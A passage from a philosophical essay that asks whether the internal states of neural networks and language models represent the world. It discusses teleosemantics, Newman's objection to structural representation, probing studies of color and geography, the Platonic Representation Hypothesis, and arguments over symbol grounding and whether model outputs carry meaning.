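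Another objection is that training rewards the output of the whole network, and a later component may correct the mistakes of an earlier one. One commenter imagines perfect object recognition built from components that each respond to something like "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", as long as there are enough of them in the right arrangement. No single component would then have the function of detecting horses. This seems to me the most serious problem for extending teleosemantics from frogs to networks, because there would be no horse-detecting state whose content the theory could explain. We would need experiments to find out whether the problem applies to a given network.

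An apparent error can also come from the researcher's tools. Interpretability researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features. If its "cat" feature responds to raccoons, the original network may still tell the two apart, and the confusion may come from the autoencoder. Another commenter blames the choice of labels, because someone who compares activations only with the animals present, and not with what the image looks like, will see a mismatch even where the network has registered the appearance correctly.

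One commenter tries to defend the correlation theory by treating errors as approximations. A state that represents horses could respond to any image close enough to an image of a horse, which would cover the cow at night. Santa Claus is harder to explain this way, because there is no real Santa for anything to resemble. A child learns about Santa from adults, who talk much as they would if Santa existed. The resemblance therefore has to be between what adults say and what they would say if Santa were real, as the child understands it, and the child may misunderstand. The theory then has to explain how the child's earlier representations can be wrong before it can explain the child's representation of Santa.

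Others question whether interpretability needs to settle any of this, since a researcher who knew everything that triggers a state and everything it causes could predict what the network will do without knowing what the state means. That is true, but nobody can list every input in advance. Suppose a state that responds to cats also responds to a picture of a raccoon taken at dusk. It could mean "cat" and be mistaken in poor light, or it could mean "cat or raccoon", and only the second reading predicts that it will respond to the same raccoon at noon. One commenter proposes testing whether current methods can tell such states apart by training small networks on noisy signals, with rewards that favor imperfect detectors. The experimenters would know in advance which detectors should make mistakes, and could compare that with their tools' results.

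## Whether matching structure makes a representation faithful

On a good floor plan, the spot for shelf 8 lies between the spots for shelves 7 and 9 because the shelf itself stands between them. Philosophers call this a structural representation. Cummins's theory of content relies on such representations, which are appealing because their accuracy doesn't depend on how they are used. A plan with two shelves swapped is inaccurate even if nobody follows it, or if everyone who does happens to find the right shelf.

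### Isomorphism and homomorphism

Suppose shelves 7, 8, 9 and 10 stand in a row from north to south, and the robot stores the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 for them. One shelf is north of another exactly when its number is smaller. This pairing is an isomorphism because each shelf has its own number, no number is left over, and the pairing preserves the relation in both directions. In symbols, R(x, y) holds if and only if S(f(x), f(y)) holds, where f(x) is the number stored for shelf x, R is "north of" and S is "smaller than".

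A homomorphism requires less than an isomorphism. If R(x, y) holds, S(f(x), f(y)) must hold too, but S(f(x), f(y)) can hold when R(x, y) doesn't, and f may map several items to the same one. Suppose the robot stores only a zone number, 1 for shelves 7 and 8 and 2 for shelves 9 and 10. Whenever one shelf is at least as far north as another, its zone number is no larger. But shelves 7 and 8 have the same number, so the robot can't tell which is farther north. Most useful maps leave out distinctions like this one.

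Structural fidelity comes in degrees and depends on the relations being compared. A subway map preserves the order of the stations but not the distances between them. Matching structure also doesn't determine which place a map represents. The robot's numbers would fit a second warehouse with the same layout equally well, and so would a row of four parked cars.

### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know the physical world behind our perceptions only by its structure. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this would amount to knowing almost nothing. His argument works for any structure:

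1. Take a set of items with some relation R among them.
2. Take any other collection that contains the same number of things.
3. Pair the items with the things in any way at all.
4. Let S be the relation that holds between two things exactly when R holds between their partners.
5. S exists, because a relation in the mathematical sense is just a set of pairs. The pairing is therefore an isomorphism.

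The claim that the world contains some relation with a given structure can be false only if the world contains too few things. Russell conceded this in a letter to Newman.

The same argument applies to internal states. Suppose a system has three states, a, b and c, with b close to both of the others and a far from c. Engineers want them to stand for red, orange and yellow, where orange resembles both of the others. One of the six possible pairings matches a with orange, b with red and c with yellow. This looks wrong because red isn't the middle color, but the structures still match if two colors count as "linked" whenever one of them is red. Red is then linked to orange and yellow, which are not linked to each other, just as b is close to a and c, which are far from each other. Similar definitions work for the other pairings.

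If "linked" is rejected as an artificial relation and only real similarity counts, the four pairings that put red or yellow in the middle are excluded. But a-b-c can still stand for either red-orange-yellow or yellow-orange-red. Both pairings preserve nearness perfectly, and nothing inside the system determines which one is correct. If a yellow label triggers state a, the system has made a mistake under the first pairing but not under the second.

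Finer structure can decide between the two pairings. If orange is closer to yellow than to red, and b is closer to c than to a, only the first pairing preserves the distances. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes an experiment by Schnaus and colleagues that relied on such uneven distances. Using only the distances inside an image model and inside a language model, without any paired examples, they sorted pictures into ten named categories with 51.1 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 10 percent. The reversed pairing is therefore less of a problem for rich representations than for three colors. But the experimenters had already chosen which words and pictures to compare, and had chosen similarity as the relation to match. Newman's objection is that structure alone doesn't determine those choices.

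### Use and causal links

The usual reply is that structure counts only if the system uses it and has the right causal links to the world. In Nicholas Shea's version, the system's processing must be sensitive to a relation among its internal states, and the matching relation in the world must matter to the system's task. This rules out "linked", because an ordinary warehouse robot never succeeds or fails because a pair of colors includes red.

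It doesn't rule out the reversed pairing. When the robot can't find a bin with the right label, it might try the most similar color. It would then go from a to b, and from c to b, which is sensible on either pairing. Only a connection between the states and actual colors can decide between the pairings, such as red labels triggering a through the camera, or a sending the robot to the red bins. One such connection is enough here, because once a stands for red, b has to stand for orange and c for yellow. Structure can thus extend reference from a few anchored states to the rest, which is substantial, though less than Cummins wanted from it. Because causes now help to fix content, the disjunction problem returns for the anchored states.

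Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, make a similar point about systems whose states connect only to one another. They argue that even if some of those states resemble things in the world, one still has to explain how the resemblance makes the states about those things. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, instead emphasize conceptual role, the relationships among internal states. In their view, meaning arises from these relationships, so a model could capture important aspects of meaning without referring to anything. The word "dragon" supports their view because, as Ramidi and Scharp point out, it has nearly the same neighbors in English and Portuguese, such as "serpent" and "monster", although there are no dragons. Conceptual role explains well how two speakers can mean the same thing, but it is less helpful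 with the robot, whose map has to be right about one particular building.

### Colors and places in models trained on text

A language model trained only on text receives no visual input, so we might expect its states to lack even the structure of the visible world. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether they do, using 18 common English color terms. They located each term in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distance corresponds to how different two colors look to people. They then gave three language models simple sentences that differed only in the color and the object, and averaged the activations for each color.

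Their first test compared the similarities between colors in the model with those in CIELAB. The measure, Kendall's τ, is 1 if the two rankings of similarities agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. The best layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 0.24, which means the model and the color space agreed about 62 percent of the time on which of two similarities was greater. When the researchers shuffled the colors, the match was no longer statistically significant. In the second test, they fitted a linear formula that predicts CIELAB coordinates from activations. For BERT, it explained 76 percentage points more of the variance than with shuffled colors.

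Much simpler methods came close to BERT's scores. Counts of which words occur near each other scored up to 0.17 on the first test and 72 points on the second. FastText, which assigns each word one fixed list of numbers, scored 0.23 and 72. So simple methods can recover a good deal of the structure of color from text, and BERT added a little. The match is also with human color perception, which CIELAB describes, rather than with the physics of light.

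Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, ran what amounts to an experimental version of Newman's objection, though their aim was to rule out memorization. They showed the language model GPT-3 examples of color names paired with RGB codes, the three numbers that specify a color on a screen. The examples covered primary and secondary colors and shades of red, and the model had to name colors from elsewhere in the space. In a second condition, they rotated the whole color space, so that "red" was paired with another color's code while the relations between colors stayed the same. In a third, they assigned the names at random.

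GPT-3 named 23 percent of the new colors correctly in the true world, 21 percent in the rotated worlds and 11 percent in the random one. For compass directions the figures were 30, 29 and 8 percent. The marking was lenient, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red", and none of the smaller GPT-2 models got above 14 percent in the true world on any of the tests. Patel and Pavlick compare the task to being lost in the woods, where someone who points east and calls it north will lead you to conclude that west is south. GPT-3 had learned how colors relate to one another and how directions do, but those relations fitted a rotated assignment of names about as well as the true one, so the examples in the prompt had to establish which name went with which color or direction.

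Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fed the names of 39,585 places to the Llama-2 models and trained a linear probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. They measured accuracy by R², the share of variation in the true coordinates that the predictions account for. On places the probe had not seen, R² for the largest model was 0.911 for the world and 0.864 for the United States, but only 0.359 for New York City.

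Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that a probe could produce a map even if the model had none. If the model represented only which country each place is in, the probe could learn the countries' locations from its training data and put every place at the center of its country. The geometry would then be in the probe. To check for this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to a place's true location than its own predicted position was, so guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to place the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong coordinates. They called this weak evidence that the model itself had learned the layout.

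Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for signs that a model uses such information. They found that fixing the activation of a single neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model changed the decade in which the model placed a song, film or book. This is evidence that the model uses information about time, but the experiment did not cover space.

More recent work has made the country explanation look stronger. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the analysis on the same places, using fixed word vectors instead of Llama-2's activations. These vectors record which words tend to occur together, and averaging them does not process context. They still reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama-2. Llama-2's advantage came mostly from putting places in the right country. Every representation Barenholtz tried ordered places poorly within countries. Fixed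 vectors for individual Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places that share a name, did as well as Pythia-2.8B, a small language model.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers an explanation of where the map comes from. How often two place names occur together depends mainly on how far apart the places are. The paper proves that simple word-vector models trained on such text arrange places on a curved sheet, like a map, and its experiments show similar patterns in larger models. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that in models fine-tuned to locate places from descriptions, the later layers carry the most precise location information. It used a nonlinear probe, which can extract more from the activations than a linear probe but can also compute more of the location itself.

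These findings weaken the case that a successful probe shows a model has learned more than word statistics, but they don't show that the structure is absent. People mention neighboring towns together partly because the towns are near each other, so word statistics partly reflect real distances, and a map derived from them can be as faithful as one derived from a survey. This map is coarse, though, and separates countries better than it arranges the places within them. Researchers use street networks and board games to test the separate question of whether a model can use such a map to find its way.

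### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

If words and pictures both reflect the same world, models trained on either might develop similar structures. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In the analogy, pictures and texts are the shadows, and models gradually recover the reality that casts them.

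Testing this requires a way to compare models whose activations have nothing in common numerically. A model turns each input into a vector, a list of numbers. The inner product of two vectors measures how similarly the model represents the two inputs, and the table of inner products for all pairs is the model's kernel. Rotating all the vectors together changes their numbers but not the kernel. Kernel alignment is the degree to which two kernels agree. To compare an image model with a language model, researchers take captioned pictures and compare the image model's kernel for the pictures with the language model's kernel for the captions.

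Huh and colleagues mostly measured agreement about nearest neighbors. For a photograph of a ferry, they compared the ten pictures that the image model places closest to it with the ten captions that the language model places closest to its caption. If two of those captions belong to those pictures, the score for that item is 0.2, and the alignment is the average over all items. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. Language models that were better at predicting text also aligned better with vision models. The highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, though this is well above the 0.01 or so expected by chance with ten neighbors and 1,024 items. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a major difference.

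They suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations suit many tasks than suit one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and neural networks favor simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealized world made up of discrete events:

1. Each kind of observation, such as pictures or words, matches the events one to one.
2. A certain type of learner, trained to tell observations that occur close together from those that don't, ends up with inner products equal to log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))], plus a constant. This quantity, called pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance.
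3. One-to-one observations preserve the probabilities of the events.
4. The learner therefore arrives at the same kernel, up to a constant, whether it sees pictures or words.

Results on color partly confirm this. Huh and colleagues derived one layout of colors from how often colors occur together in photographs and another from language models. The two layouts were roughly the same and resembled the layout in human perception. But the first premise is false of most real data. Captions leave out some of the information in a solar eclipse, for example, and a photograph can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech." When Huh and colleagues made captions more detailed, alignment rose, as one would expect if missing information limits convergence.

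The captions also specify which text goes with which picture, and this is the mapping that Newman showed structure can't supply. Kernel alignment measures whether two models agree under that mapping, but it doesn't compare either model with the world.

### Recalculating the convergence

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. The problem is worst for centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares entire kernels rather than only nearest neighbors. Its score for two unrelated models rises with the ratio of vector dimensions to items, which went as high as 8 in the picture-caption comparisons. Larger models have vectors with more dimensions, so they look more alike even if they have nothing in common. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best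 match among all pairs of layers. With more pairs, the best score is higher by chance. These results concern similarity scores between models, although Landau and Keren's summary suggests they concern correlations between activations and a property of interest.

To correct the score, researchers shuffle the captions so that they no longer match their pictures, recompute the whole score, including the search for the best layers, and repeat this many times. The threshold is the score that only about 5 percent of the shuffles exceed. It becomes the new zero, and a perfect score remains 1. If the raw score is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the corrected score is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.2.

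Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbor measure stayed near 0.85. As language models become more capable, their representations match those of vision models more closely in which items are neighbors, but not in how far apart items are, even at close range. The same pattern appeared with video. They call the weaker claim, that models converge on shared neighborhoods, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They say that it "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic one, because models that shared their full geometry would share their neighborhoods too.

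That defense is fair to the 2024 experiments, which relied mainly on nearest neighbors, but it also shows how far the hypothesis goes beyond their evidence. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks standards of agreement from weak to strong, and finds that the Platonic claim requires the strongest standard while the evidence for it meets only one near the weakest. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that among language models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights, untrained models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with only 0.612 for trained ones. Since an untrained network has learned nothing about reality, part of the similarity must come from the networks' shared design. However, CKA needs more correction than the other measures, so the size of this gap is weak evidence about whether models share nearest neighbors.

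### What agreement between models can show

Landau and Keren accept that models may be becoming more similar. They distinguish a modest reading of the hypothesis, that models share a statistical model of whatever generates their data, from the realist reading, that models are uncovering the structure of reality. They object to the realist reading because alignment scores don't settle what a state represents. They recommend studying what a structure does in a particular task by finding the components that carry it and tracing how they contribute to success and failure. This requirement that the system use the structure also answers Newman's objection.

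Ramidi and Scharp break the hypothesis into five claims:

1. Models trained on different kinds of data share a structure.
2. The shared structure is growing.
3. It represents the world accurately.
4. Its accuracy is increasing.
5. It represents the fundamental structure of reality.

They defend the first, reject the fifth and take no stand on the others. One of their arguments is that the shared structure includes dragons. Another comes from John Locke. If you warm one hand and cool the other, then put both in the same water, it feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. Some of our categories describe how things affect us, and models could all acquire those categories without getting any closer to what the world is like in itself. Mendelovici's example of color strengthens the worry. If color experience is always wrong about surfaces, then models that learn the human layout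 of colors will make the same mistake as people and as each other.

A defender can reply that stories and pictures of dragons are also part of the world, and that Huh and colleagues count anything that gives rise to observations as an "event". This reply answers the counterexample only if "reality" includes human culture and perception. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers still don't agree on what the models are supposed to be converging on.

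The neighborhood evidence supports the first two claims, but only in a limited form. Models trained on pictures, text and video overlap far more than chance in which things they represent as similar, and better models overlap more. The third and fourth claims require a comparison with the world, which the studies of places provide. In those studies, the larger Llama-2 models did better than the smaller ones, though the map still mostly sorts places by country. These measurements provide no evidence for or against the fifth claim.

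A common world is still a plausible explanation for the agreement between models. The main alternative is that the models share a human selection of the world, because people took the photographs, wrote the captions and chose what to put on the internet. Researchers could test these explanations by looking for the same neighborhoods in models trained on data that nobody selected or described, such as continuous recordings from weather stations or seismometers.

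## Whether language models' internal states are about the world

A state can misrepresent the world only if it is about the world. Suppose a harbor town has a lighthouse 38 meters tall. An early guidebook confused it with another lighthouse and gave its height as 83 meters, and nearly every later book and website copied the figure. A language model trained on these texts answers "83 meters" when asked how tall the lighthouse is.

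Anyone who knows the lighthouse will call that answer false, but it is less clear that anything inside the model is false. If the state behind the answer represents the lighthouse's height, it is wrong by 45 meters. If it represents the number that usually appears in texts about the lighthouse, or what people believe the height to be, it is right. The model would give the same answer in all three cases.

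Developers first pre-train the network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text. They then fine-tune it, often using people's judgments of its answers. What the network learns about a lighthouse, for example, comes from what people wrote about it and what they think of the model's replies, not from the lighthouse itself.

### The Chinese Room, the dictionary and the octopus

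In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook and a supply of Chinese characters. When people outside pass him a question, he matches its shapes against the rulebook and passes back the shapes it prescribes. His answers read like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand the questions or the answers. Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, because the man does everything a computer does when it runs a program. Critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and still not understand.

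The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked a related question about meaning in 1990, which he called the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary might look up the word for "lighthouse" and find the words for "tower" and "lamp", but looking those up would only lead to more words. A program that manipulates symbols by their shapes has the same problem unless something connects at least some of the symbols to things in the world.

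Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the problem to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on neighboring islands send each other telegraph messages over an undersea cable. A brilliant octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers both castaways. Bender and Koller thought it would give itself away when asked a question such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so in their version the castaways may never notice. Even then, the octopus's messages seem to mean something only to the castaways. If one of them asks how tall the lighthouse is and the octopus sends the signals for "83 meters", it is hard to say that the octopus is mistaken about the lighthouse, even if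 the height is wrong.

Searle's story is about understanding, and the other two are at least partly about whether symbols refer to anything. Reference can occur without understanding. Neurons in the visual cortex, for example, represent edges but do not understand them. Coelho Mollo and Millière stress, in a summary of their work for a philosophy blog, that a system can have states with content without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. One commenter objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. That is true, but Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that some of a model's states are about things outside it, not that the model understands those things.

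### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière's article on the vector grounding problem, which appeared in its final form in February 2026, argues that language models can have such states. A language model works with vectors where older programs worked with symbols, but lists of numbers that relate only to other lists of numbers seem no better off than the words in the dictionary. The article distinguishes five things that researchers call grounding:

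- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it stands for, such as "lighthouse" to lighthouses.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to representations used in seeing and acting, such as a remembered image of a lighthouse.
- Relational grounding connects a word to other words, such as "tower" and "lamp".
- Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to settle on a shared reading, for instance whether "the light" means the lamp or the building.
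- Epistemic grounding connects words to stored information, such as an entry in a database of lighthouses.

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four kinds connect one representation to another. We would still have to explain how a remembered image or a database entry is about lighthouses. They allow an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences people draw with them.

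This argument works against anyone who thinks that adding pictures to a model is enough for grounding. It works less well against Harnad, whose early proposal they classify as sensorimotor. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), his reply to a draft of their paper, Harnad agrees that grounding connects words to their referents. On his view, the ability to recognize apples and do things with them connects the word "apple" to apples. That ability isn't another representation of apples, so his account doesn't just link words to more representations.

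Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for referential grounding. A state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Both conditions come from teleosemantics, with training taking the place of evolution. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the content of such states intrinsic. It amounts to original intentionality, even though people's thoughts helped to produce it.

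### Information at second hand

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model can satisfy the first condition through text. Their example is enriched uranium, which most people have never been near but can think and talk about because they have heard or read about it. People write about a world they see and act in, so patterns in their writing reflect that world. Stories tend to mention events in the order they happened, for example, and sentences tend to put related things close together. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts other parts of their case but accepts this one, since people are also often connected to the things they talk about through other people's words.

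The 83-meter figure carries no information about the lighthouse, because it came from a different tower and the guidebook would have printed it whatever the real height was. The model's state could still be about the lighthouse, because teleosemantics allows a state to fail at what its mechanism was selected for. If the model has a general mechanism for storing the heights of buildings, and that mechanism exists because it usually carries information about those heights, then the 83-meter figure could be one of its failures. Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that a model that sometimes hallucinates can still have states about the world.

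Harnad denies that the uranium example applies to language models. People can learn a new word from a definition only because they already know what enough of the words in it refer to. A dictionary study he worked on found that about 1,000 words would be enough to define all the rest, but a learner has to ground those 1,000 in some other way. People born blind can learn about color from others because they have touched, heard and moved among things, and understand the explanations in those terms. Harnad argues in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* that a language model has no starting set of grounded words, so it can't ground others indirectly. He calls its performance cheating with other people's crib notes. It can still teach a new word to a person who has the starting set, just as a dictionary can.

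Harnad has found a real difference between people and language models. A person who has only read about uranium has still handled heavy objects and metals, and Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that language models are unusual in depending completely on other people's words. But the first condition requires only a causal chain, which a text-trained model plainly has. If 1,000 directly grounded words are also necessary, it must be for some reason other than the need for information. Harnad's reason is that a word must mean something to the system that uses it, which leads back toward Searle's question about understanding.

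### What pre-training selects for

Causal chains are everywhere, so most of the burden falls on the second condition. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting tokens, from ultimate functions that it may perform by predicting tokens. In the same way, a salesperson dials telephone numbers in order to sell things. Their more tentative argument is that pre-training alone can produce ultimate functions that involve the world:

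1. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations.
2. A network can therefore predict text more economically by tracking the situation than by memorizing the descriptions.
3. Training favors economical solutions, so it favors states that track the situation.
4. Those states persist because they carry information about the situation, and so they have the function of carrying it.

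Coelho Mollo and Millière's main evidence is a network trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello. Researchers found directions in its activations that encode whose piece, if any, is on each square. When they edited the activations to flip a piece, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pre-training to work this way only in limited domains, because few subjects have rules as strict as a board game's.

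Othello also differs from most subjects because legal games cannot contain a false report of a move, so tracking the board is the same as tracking the source of the text. Nearly every text about the lighthouse gives the wrong height, so a network that tracked the tower's real height would predict "38" and lose accuracy on them. The simplest state for predicting those texts tracks the height people give. The argument therefore explains why a network might come to represent what produced the words, but where most texts are wrong, what it represents is people's opinion.

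*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues for the stricter conclusion that, even granting teleosemantics, the activations of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning which words appear together. On that account the lighthouse state is correct, because "83" does appear with the lighthouse's name. If the account is meant to cover every network that predicts sequences, Othello is a problem for it. The board encoding predicts moves in games the network has never seen, and the effects of intervening on it are easier to explain by the pieces on the board than by which moves appear together. There is no comparable evidence for the lighthouse, and co-occurrence statistics explain the model's answer just as well.

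### What fine-tuning selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière rely more on fine-tuning. Developers commonly show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and adjust the model's weights to make answers like the preferred one more likely. In a simplified example, the judges always prefer the answer with fewer falsehoods. Internal states that carry accurate information about the world help produce the preferred answers. Training preserves these states for that reason, so carrying the information becomes their function. Real judges also look for helpfulness and harmlessness, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these depend on the world too, since advice helps only if it works.

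But judges can prefer only what they believe is true. Suppose that one company's judges look up the lighthouse in a guidebook and reward "83 meters", while another company's judges consult a surveyor and reward "38 meters". The second company's model will probably learn the right answer. The first company's training has reinforced the wrong one, and would have selected against an accurate internal state. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations toward human beliefs as expressed in texts and judges' labels. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly argues that in both stages of training, a model has access to truths only through people, who can easily distort them.

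Defenders of the world-directed reading can answer that a state's function depends on the whole history of rewards, not on one question. Judges are right about most things, often because somebody checked, so facts about the world explain most of the rewards. The lighthouse is an exception, like the black dot that fools a frog. This reply is reasonable, but the judges' beliefs explain the same rewards and the lighthouse case too. The frog raised the same difficulty, since its food was both nutritious and small, dark and moving. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard worries about exactly which content a state has as misguided once theories of content are treated as scientific explanations. That is easier to accept when the same cases count as errors under each candidate content, but in the lighthouse case the state is false if it is about the world and true if it is about what the judges believe.

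Some kinds of training give a clearer reason to think that a model's states are about the world. Suppose developers reward a model for writing programs that pass tests. The tests reflect what someone wanted, but if a bug makes a program fail them, the model loses the reward even if every programmer who read the code believed it would run. A model might therefore have states about how programs behave, while its states concerning lighthouses are about what people think.

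Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects to applying teleosemantics to language models. The theory became credible as an account of animals that could not speak, whose states evolved to help them feed and flee. Training instead selects language models for saying the right thing, and if anything in that process is connected to the world, it is the human raters. A frog that snaps at the wrong things starves regardless of what other frogs believe, but nothing comparable happens to a model that gives the wrong height. The objection is convincing for the lighthouse example, but it applies less well to training in which something other than human judgment determines the reward.

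Grindrod objects instead that fine-tuning is a fairly marginal procedure and that models were already impressive without it, so it would be odd if it made the difference between having intentionality and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive performance and intentionality are separate matters. Many simple organisms have states with content, and a short period of training can introduce a new standard of success. This answers the objection as Grindrod puts it, but leaves open how far the new standard reaches. Fine-tuning usually keeps a model close to its earlier behavior, and judges see answers on only some subjects. If no judge asked about lighthouses or anything similar, it is hard to see how the judges' preferences gave the lighthouse state a function. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a limit like this, since they claim grounding only for domains in which the tuning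 emphasized factual accuracy.

### Cameras and bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's internal states to be about the world. On their view, letting the model see the lighthouse through a camera would not settle the matter. Cameras and bodies are unnecessary if training on text can satisfy both conditions. To show that having a camera or a body is not sufficient, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe systems that have one but lack the right history.

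CLIP is a model that learns to match photographs with their captions. Its training rewards only correct matches, so matching a photograph of the lighthouse with the caption "our 83-meter lighthouse" counts as a success whether or not the height is right. SayCan joins a language model to a robot. The language model breaks a spoken request into steps and the robot carries them out, but the robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so they don't change what its states are about.

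Suppose a drone delivers lamp parts to the gallery at the top of the lighthouse and relies on the model for the height. It climbs to 83 meters, but the gallery isn't there. In a system like SayCan, the next drone will also climb to 83 meters. But if every failed delivery adjusts the model's weights, the state that sends the drone to that height will not last, because of the tower's actual height rather than anything people have written. Newer robot models come closer to this. RT-2 and OpenVLA start from models trained on text or on text and images, and developers then train them to turn camera images and instructions into successful movements. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière add Google's Gemini Robotics and the π-series from the company Physical Intelligence. They say that training preserves at least some states in these systems because those states help bring about a certain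 result in the world.

Harnad agrees that a robot could ground its words, but he says it must learn by trial and error to do the right thing with the right kind of thing, not just receive images and name what is in them. He also adds a much stronger requirement, that the robot's abilities be indistinguishable from a person's over a lifetime. The drone example shows why action helps, since a system that acts can discover a mistake that every text repeats. But it doesn't support the stronger requirement, because a drone that could only deliver parts to towers would still be wrong about this tower.

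Both sides treat grounding as something a system either has or lacks. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, instead propose auditing it separately for each task and setting. Two of the criteria are whether a system's meanings match the intended ones and whether its states arose because they led to success at that kind of task. A robot told to pick up the red mug to the left of the bowl might meet both criteria in its own kitchen. Quigley and Maynard judge that text-trained models match intended meanings well on linguistic tasks but lack a history of success at tasks in the world. The lighthouse model also fails the first criterion if the intended meaning is the true height, but meets it if the auditor takes the intended meaning from the guidebooks.

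### Outputs without intentions

So far we have assumed that the answer "83 meters" at least means something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny this in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have meanings on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models do not have those intentions.

They support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a baseball bat, and everyone else can see that and assumes she is talking about sports equipment. The argument is that Sita has still said something false, because by "bat" she meant the animal. Such an intention can be implicit. Sita only needs to have separate concepts for the two kinds of bat, one of which explains why she spoke.

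For the second premise, they look at how language models process text. A tokenizer cuts text into pieces according to how often strings of characters occur, so the pieces need not be units of meaning. The word "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the writer meant. A network of this type can also process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in it marks its numbers as coming from language. They conclude that if such a system has implicit beliefs at all, those beliefs are about correlations between tokens.

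The claim about "bat" is true of the vector that enters the network but not of the activations that follow. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe how training encourages vectors that depend on context, so a sentence about caves and a sentence about baseball lead to different activations for the same word. Those activations could serve the same role as Sita's two concepts. The point about proteins seems to set too strict a requirement for representation, since a neuron in the visual cortex represents edges without registering that its input comes from an eye.

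Another of their arguments is harder to answer. Suppose a community speaks English*, which has the same sentences as English but gives them very different meanings. A model trained on the same texts in that community would end up with the same weights and outputs, so the model seems to be insensitive to meaning. Externalists, who think that content depends partly on facts outside the system, can consistently reply that the two models have different contents because they have different histories. But then, as with Dennett's coin detector, nobody could tell from the weights alone whether the lighthouse state is about a lighthouse.

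To explain why a language model's output seems meaningful, Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare it to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like a sentence. People who read the trail pretend that an English speaker wrote it, which gives it what the paper calls ersatz meaning. With language models, this pretense is often a good way to learn things. On this view, the output "83 meters" is neither true nor false, and a tourist who acquires a false belief by relying on it has made the error, not the model. Even if this is right about outputs, it does not settle whether internal states are about the world. Words depend on speakers' intentions because they are conventional signs that could have meant something else, whereas a neuron can represent an edge without anyone intending it to.

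### Meaning from the community

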